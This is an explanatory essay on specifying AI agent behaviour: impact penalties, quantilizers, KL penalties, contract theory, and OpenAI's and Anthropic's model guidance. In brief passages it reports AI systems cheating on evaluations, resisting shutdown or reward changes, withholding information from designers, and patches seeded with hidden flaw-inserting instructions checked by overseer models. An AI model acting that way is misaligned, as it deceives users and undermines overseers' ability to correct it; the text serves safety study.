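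Earlier methods only checked whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A longer route leaves the box movable, but neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. The agent took the short route under the older measure, which gave both routes the maximum penalty, and the longer route under relative reachability.

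Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

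If doing nothing leaves three goals with values of 10, 10 and 5, and an action changes them to 8, 10 and 6, the fraction is (2 + 0 + 1)/25 = 0.12. The agent is penalized for the gain as well as the loss. If only losses were penalized, it could prevent people from switching it off without any penalty, because staying on only improves its ability to achieve goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements people want.

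Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each with a different possible failure, and it passed all five. Relative reachability, as they ran it, passed three. In the other two, it disabled an off-switch and undid its own work, respectively. They expected it to pass all five if it used the same baseline and the same penalty for gains as their method, so the test is stronger evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure effects on goals or on states. Their method worked with as few as five random goals, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

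### Compared with what?

An impact penalty needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices can lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stops other people from changing things | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
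| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent overlooks delayed harm | It puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks several steps later |

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both preferred the last of these. To catch delayed harm, the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from now on, both with and without its latest action. This requires a model of the world. A version of attainable utility preservation without such a model failed the off-switch test.

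The prediction also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to know that a car should do this by default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions another reference point, taken from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. It is used to judge results rather than to calculate a penalty, but it avoids treating inaction as the default.

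### Impact penalties since 2019

The original methods worked on grids small enough for a computer to evaluate every state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended this work to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die. With just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

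*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score actions, and penalizes each action for the difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. It also removes the need to guess *λ*. After each action, *λ* changes by *η* × (*ℓ* − *α*), where *α* is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, *η* is a step size, and *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so *λ* can stay steady only if one action in 20 does harm.

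They tested this on 300 real software problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches. The most thorough one had a 50% chance of carrying secret instructions to add a security flaw, and the quickest served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches. Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but let in flaws 55.0% of the time, while always choosing the quick one solved 12.0% and let in none. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the system let in flaws 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. It therefore met the target, but recovered less than a seventh of the solutions lost by always choosing the quick patch.

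The guarantee requires a harmless baseline action and reliable reports of harm, though the reports can arrive late or contain some noise. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare disasters because the guarantee concerns a long-run rate.

Penalties can also discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5% and lowered the success rate of the agents asking for help by the same amount. This penalty applied to a harm specified in advance, so it is less general than relative reachability.

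Other recent work also considers reversibility but doesn't use a penalty. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed one. The proposed call can score 1 if the sequence would undo it completely, less depending on what would be left unrestored, and 0 if its effects are irreversible. Buying a ticket with a 10% cancellation charge might score 0.9. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) have the maker of each tool declare whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys, and require the user's approval before anything destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Small models trained on such tools learned to ask first, but this carried over only partly to tools they hadn't seen. The declarations also have to be correct. If the maker of a booking tool labels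 "cancel" as an ordinary write, the agent may cancel the colleague's seat without asking.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The most widely used rule of this kind is part of how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, called the reference policy. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which for a new distribution *P* and a reference *b* is

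KL(*P*‖*b*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*b*(*a*))

Training then maximises the model's expected reward minus *β* × KL. For a single choice, the best policy makes *P*(*a*) proportional to *b*(*a*) × e^(reward/*β*). Every action the reference might take therefore remains possible, and those with higher rewards become more likely.

With the clerk as the reference, the price as a negative reward and *β* = 100 euros, the booking agent would choose E about 14% of the time. It would pay 428 euros on average, with an expected harm of about 3.6. A badly wrong proxy would affect this agent more than a quantilizer. If a pricing error made E seem to cost 10 euros, the KL-penalised agent would book it 54% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would still book it 10% of the time, because it uses only the ranking and E was already the cheapest.

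*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with a KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero, while their true value is no better than the reference policy's.

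This penalty stays small when a policy makes a very rare action more common but still rare. If the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and a new policy gives it once in a thousand but is otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 100,000, the average reward rises by about 100. If the reward model's errors instead follow a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, a one-in-a-million score is only about five standard deviations above average, so the same change raises the average reward by about 0.005 standard deviations.

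Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. They describe a proxy that is right on average for every true value but has errors only when the true value is middling. The highest proxy scores then come from errors on middling answers, so strong selection yields no improvement.

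Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which seemed mostly light-tailed. Their search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best result 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03. They note that a stronger search might find more. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them, and a limit on the reward would rule them out. But Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

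Quantilizers are only partly protected against errors in the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues analyzed picking at random among all outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution, so the selection no longer provides any benefit. The limit on harm still holds.

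### What each rule takes on trust

None of these rules requires a complete list of harms, but each relies on some other knowledge.

| Rule | What somebody must already know or trust | What follows if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Every option above the threshold is acceptable | The result is acceptable |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution seldom does harm | Expected harm is at most the base harm divided by *q* |
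| Aspiration-based agent | The model of the world, and the safety criteria | Average totals stay within the target; the criteria carry no guarantee |
| Reachability or attainable-utility penalty | The baseline, the forecasts and the price of impact | Fewer side effects in tests, with no general limit on harm |
| Overman and Bayati's calibrated penalty | A harmless baseline action and reports of harm | The long-run rate of harm stays near or below the target |
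| KL penalty | The reference policy, and that large proxy errors are very rare and unrelated to true value | Optimizing the proxy also raises the true value |

For the traveller, the quantilizer probably requires the least, because travel companies have records of what human clerks booked. The records needn't include the reason no sensible clerk cancels a colleague's seat. Gaps can even help, since an agent that samples directly from past bookings can never choose something no clerk has done. A model trained to imitate the clerks is riskier, because it may assign a small probability to bookings that none of them made. If the true figure for E were 0.02 instead of 0.01, with D's reduced to 0.12, the expected harm at *q* = 0.1 would rise from 3.8 to 5.6.

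Clerks' records don't help with work that no one has done before. The agent can still use an impact penalty for such work if doing nothing is safe and it can predict what its actions will change. If either condition fails, the agent can ask its principal.

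## Written guidance and the filling of gaps

An agent can get a missing term by asking the principal who left it out. When people work for one another, missing terms often come from law, custom or later bargaining. AI companies now supply some of these terms in long public documents about how their models should behave. How well this works depends on how far a document can replace the law, custom and bargaining that support a human contract.

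### Why contracts stay incomplete

Economists measure real contracts against the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would align the agent's interests exactly with the principal's, but people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list forgetfulness, cost and several strategic reasons for this. A party may avoid mentioning a contingency because raising it would reveal information. For example, a supplier who asked for a clause on late delivery would hint that deliveries run late. Parties may also leave out a term they could easily write and enforce, because it would distort behaviour that no court can check.

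When a contract doesn't cover a decision about an asset, such as a lorry or a firm, the asset's owner often makes it. In the standard economic model, joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. If that party is the agent, the principal may do best to sell the agent the firm.

For an AI system, selling the firm would mean giving the system its principal's true values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a rougher version, in which the reward includes the wider results of a task. A program that tags photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalised for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then lower the program's reward even if nobody had thought to forbid that tag. These measures are also proxies, so the omitted-features theorem still applies to whatever they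 leave out.

The parties to a contract can fill its gaps later by renegotiating, but the first contract sets the terms on which they do so. A principal who discovers a better plan may have to pay the agent to give up the old one. A capable AI system pursuing its original reward might similarly resist a new one, or withhold information that would lead its designer to change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want designers to plan for replacing the first reward when they write it.

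### Paying for what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying well for a measurable task can worsen performance on one that can't be measured. In their example, recounted by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a bonus for test scores leads a teacher to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. Paying mechanics for each completed repair causes the same problem, because they can earn more by misleading customers about what needs repairing.

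Suppose the value of a teacher's work is √*t* + √*c*, where *t* is the hours spent on test practice and *c* is the hours spent on creative work. The table shows how one teacher might respond to three kinds of pay.

| Pay | Test practice (hours) | Creative work (hours) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Salary and a small bonus for scores | 8 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Salary and a large bonus for scores | 14 | 0 | 3.74 |

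The large bonus produces the most work but the least value. The small bonus does best here because the extra hours outweigh the worse balance between the two tasks. This comparison assumes the teacher does a reasonable job on salary alone. If the teacher did nothing without a bonus, the large bonus would be better than the salary.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall, and sometimes a designer should leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

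A trained system has conscientious habits only if training has supplied them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reference policy can serve as those habits. A weak reward then resembles the small bonus, because it moves the model only slightly from behaviour that was already acceptable. For the booking agent, an instruction to minimise the price works like a large bonus for the one thing the traveller can easily measure.

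### Terms that nobody wrote

Suppose a firm pays a worker for every box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, and there are none in the room when she starts. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks round it. A robot that is rewarded for each box, with no penalty for breaking things, knocks it over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by an implied term in the worker's contract. If she broke the vase, she might feel guilty, have to pay for it, lose her job or find it harder to get another. Implied terms also protect her, since she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Both sides are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they can work out roughly how a neutral third party would fill its gaps.

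Adding a rule about vases would not give the robot the same understanding. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody minds if the robot breaks the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the breakage matters again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want the machine to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions.

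This differs from learning what one person prefers. The traveller might be delighted with a 210-euro fare, but the people around the traveller would still condemn taking the colleague's seat. The prediction also has to change with the setting, because a rule can apply in one context and not in another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite evidence that children begin to understand this between the ages of two and three.

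### Where the analogy fails

An employer has to give a worker a reason to serve his interests, because she has interests of her own. Designers could in principle avoid this conflict with an AI system because they choose its goals, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want. The system can then increase its reward in ways that leave people worse off.

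Implied terms are backed by penalties such as fines and dismissal, which deter people because people mind them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such external penalties seem difficult to transfer to AI, and they put more hope in an internal counterpart to guilt. Courts also tend to fill a gap after the damage, relying on the prospect of paying for it to prevent the next case. If the colleague sued the travel company, the lawsuit would give the company a reason to write better instructions without giving the booking agent a reason to follow them.

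Their paper appeared in 2018, before companies trained today's large models on human writing. Those models can often predict what people would object to. OpenAI's o3, for instance, cheated in METR's tests although it could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention. The harder part of the proposal now seems to be getting the model to act on those predictions.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between terms written as rules and terms written as standards. A rule settles in advance what is allowed, as in "book no hotel above 150 euros a night". A standard states the aim and lets whoever faces the case decide how to apply it, as in "book a reasonably priced hotel".

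A rule costs more to write than a standard, because its author has to find out beforehand what a sensible limit would be, but a standard costs more to apply, because every reader has to work out what "reasonably" requires and somebody may have to settle the dispute. Suppose a travel company would spend 5,000 euros researching the rule and 10 euros on each dispute under it, while the standard would cost 500 euros to write and 100 euros per dispute. Over *n* disputes, the rule costs 5,000 + 10*n* euros and the standard 500 + 100*n*. The two cost the same at 50 disputes, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Rules are therefore better suited to situations that come up often, and standards to rare ones.

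A rule can also be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. During a trade fair, when the cheapest room in the city costs 200 euros, the 150-euro rule forbids a sensible booking. In a village with good rooms at 60 euros, it permits a wasteful booking at 150. Someone with good judgement who applies the standard will get both cases right.

Precision and latitude are separate matters, and anyone writing a document for AI models has to decide on both. A 150-euro limit is a precise rule, but it may leave hundreds of hotels to choose from, so it can still be a very partial specification. A standard may leave few acceptable choices but make it hard to tell which they are.

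Language models change the tradeoff between writing rules and leaving gaps. One document governs conversations with hundreds of millions of people, so the effort of writing a rule is spread over many uses, and even a small ambiguity comes up repeatedly. The same scale also steadily produces strange cases that no author foresaw.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company reorganised the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values can conflict. Instructions from different people can also conflict, and a chain of command determines which one the model should follow.

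The table gives the levels of authority as OpenAI (2025) defined them in the October 2025 version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation | No help with making a bomb |
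| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, through system messages | Adjustments for a user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build on the models, with some defaults from OpenAI | Developers can replace OpenAI's defaults | A shop's assistant discusses only orders |
| User | People using the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | Users and developers can replace OpenAI's defaults, but only explicitly | Truthfulness and objectivity |
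| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions. Under the 2025 version, the model should do nothing if two of them conflict. This deals with the danger of infeasible instructions, since doing nothing usually breaks no prohibition. It works less well where doing nothing is harmful, as it would be for an agent driving a car.

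One new root rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, requires models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. Under this rule, Claude Mythos 5 would have had less excuse for what it did on networks that its testers wrongly thought were isolated. But if testers mistakenly told a model that nothing it did was real, the rule would no longer apply. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since a task's direct effects can be just as real.

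The same update moved the control of side effects from the root level to the user level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the principle as introduced in September 2025 was that the model should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as it can. A companion principle compares the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope, who needs the client's explicit or implied agreement to actions, subgoals and costs.

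Users can now explicitly override the principle on side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Claude Opus, another company's model, that it makes no practical difference. The default still counts against itinerary E for the traveller who forgot about the colleague. But the colleague is less protected than before, because the traveller can waive a user-level default without the colleague's consent. If that happens, only rules the traveller can't change could still protect the colleague.

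Other parts of the new version resemble implied terms more closely. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI added a default of following relevant social norms, and its definition of care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. Mowshowitz writes that the model shouldn't generalise too far from a user's history, let it override the details of a request or give away private information.

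Under the 2025 version, text that the model comes across while working, such as web pages, quoted passages and tool results, has no authority of its own. A booking agent can therefore use an airline's page to find the price of a seat, but it doesn't have to follow an instruction on that page to cancel somebody's booking. The version does allow some tool results implied authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

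### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI treats the good of humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. It asks the models to follow the chain of command, even where some people would dislike the result. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf.

Explicit guidance also makes up for information a model usually lacks, such as the user's whole situation, what the user will do with an answer and what other safeguards exist. Even if the model could work out the right response with enough research, a written default gives similar people similar answers and lets them predict what they will get. When a model's behaviour surprises people, they can also use the text to argue about whether it is a fault or intended.

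Some of the guidance was needed only because earlier models were less capable. OpenAI once told models to show their working before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do in training. In August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that predate this kind of reasoning, and in October it retired much of its detailed advice on style. Mowshowitz objects that this advice included passages on loving humanity and being curious, which are more than matters of style.

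The October version also describes two ways to mishandle a gap. A model that takes instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate. One that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise this possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's regret as the user's decision.

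### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgement and adds a few rules. Askell and colleagues describe the constitution as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and say that all other guidance and training should agree with it. They wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

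The absolute part consists of hard constraints, which forbid certain high-stakes behaviours. Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. Outside these limits, Anthropic mostly sets out factors and priorities and asks Claude to weigh them together. It explains its reasoning even for the hard constraints, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree with them.

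When Anthropic announced the constitution, it argued that a model must know why its developers want a behaviour to act well in new situations. Broad principles can apply to cases that a specific rule does not cover, or covers badly when a model follows it too rigidly. Anthropic accepts that bright-line rules are easier to test.

The constitution is still more definite than a list of virtues. In an article featured on the University of Oxford page *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany points out that the document defines terms, ranks priorities, separates strong duties from weak ones and works through many examples. It also discloses that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and of the businesses that deploy Claude. Shany credits the company with a real contribution to transparency but thinks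 it could have gone further.

Both documents therefore set a few absolute limits and leave a much larger area in which context matters. When a model's instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI directs it to the chain of command and the intent of the people in that chain, while Anthropic relies more on the model's own character. Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened this difference, despite the new emphasis on values.

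### When an agent should ask

Both approaches leave cases where neither the text nor good judgement can supply the missing fact. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes every file. The model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about them where appropriate. Mowshowitz reports that the newer version also suggests covering every reading of an ambiguous request if possible. That suits a written answer, which can address each reading in turn, but a booking agent shouldn't buy a separate ticket for each reading.

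Questions take up the principal's time, so an agent can't ask about everything. Let *p* be the probability that the answer would change what the agent does, *L* the average loss that the change would prevent and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a programmer tells an agent to "delete the old branch" and six branches are equally likely to be the one meant, a guess will be wrong five times out of six. The agent is then justified in asking which branch the programmer means if deleting the wrong one would cause a serious loss.

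The traveller's case is less obvious. If the agent asked about E and the traveller refused it, the agent would book D, reducing the harm from 20 to 2. But suppose a fare like E appears on only one trip in 100. Asking a general question before every trip would prevent an average of 18/100 = 0.18 points of harm per question, and the traveller might soon stop reading the questions. If the agent asked only when a booking affected somebody else's property, each question about a fare like E would prevent 18 points.

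The selective agent has to notice the problem first. If it does so with probability *n* when such a fare is on sale, the expected harm is 2*n* + 20(1 − *n*), which is 11 if it notices half the time and 3.8 if it notices nine times in ten. Current agents often fail at this stage. In the maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, agents with missing information usually guessed instead of stopping. Giving agents an acceptable alternative helps, such as the option that Zhong and colleagues tested, which lets the agent hand over to a human.

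An agent that asks many questions may still be untrustworthy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a willingness to seek human input could show that a system shares its principal's aims, since such a system loses less when it is overruled. They conclude that the number of questions would be a poor signal. A misaligned system could ask only where it already agrees with people. A booking agent might consult the traveller about window seats on every trip and then book E without asking.

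Supervision can also make an agent less diligent. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, agents put less effort into gathering information when the principal has both the right to overrule them and the knowledge to do it. The principal may get better-informed agents by staying ignorant, which amounts to a promise not to interfere. Applying this to AI systems is speculative, and a principal who stays ignorant can't catch a booking like E.

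### Judgement that generalises, rules that can be checked

The best evidence for supporters of judgement comes from cases that written rules miss. A rule against changing other people's bookings excludes E but permits a fare that uses up a relative's air miles. An agent that understood why people object to E would probably avoid that fare too, without another rule. OpenAI partly agrees. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that explicit rules can't fully capture, such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

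The objection to relying on an agent's judgement is that nobody can predict it. Software can check a proposed booking against a list of the traveller's own reservations and block it if it would affect anything else. Enforcing "be considerate" would require a second judge, which could also be wrong. Tests of past decisions help only if they included cases like the one that matters. OpenAI also objects on political grounds that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no text through which to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all these decisions.

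OpenAI wants rules substantive enough that, given a realistic prompt, one reader can write an answer that another will recognise as clearly following or breaking them. Mowshowitz doubts that the new examples achieve this, because many have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on writing such documents and identifies eight open problems.

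A written rule is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. A shield blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent intends, whereas the model has to learn a rule in the Model Spec or the constitution through training. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and fail to cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that later lead it to behave wrongly. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. Both documents make violations easier to recognise but don't prevent them.

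The choice between rules and judgement should depend largely on how common a situation is and how serious a mistake would be. In common situations, a rule takes little effort per use, and people can check it against many examples. Both companies already prefer a rule where a mistake would be catastrophic and the people writing the rule can describe it. Judgement is easier to justify in rare situations where a mistake would be tolerable. Serious harms that nobody has foreseen remain a problem for both approaches, because no one has written a rule for them or tested the agent's judgement on them.
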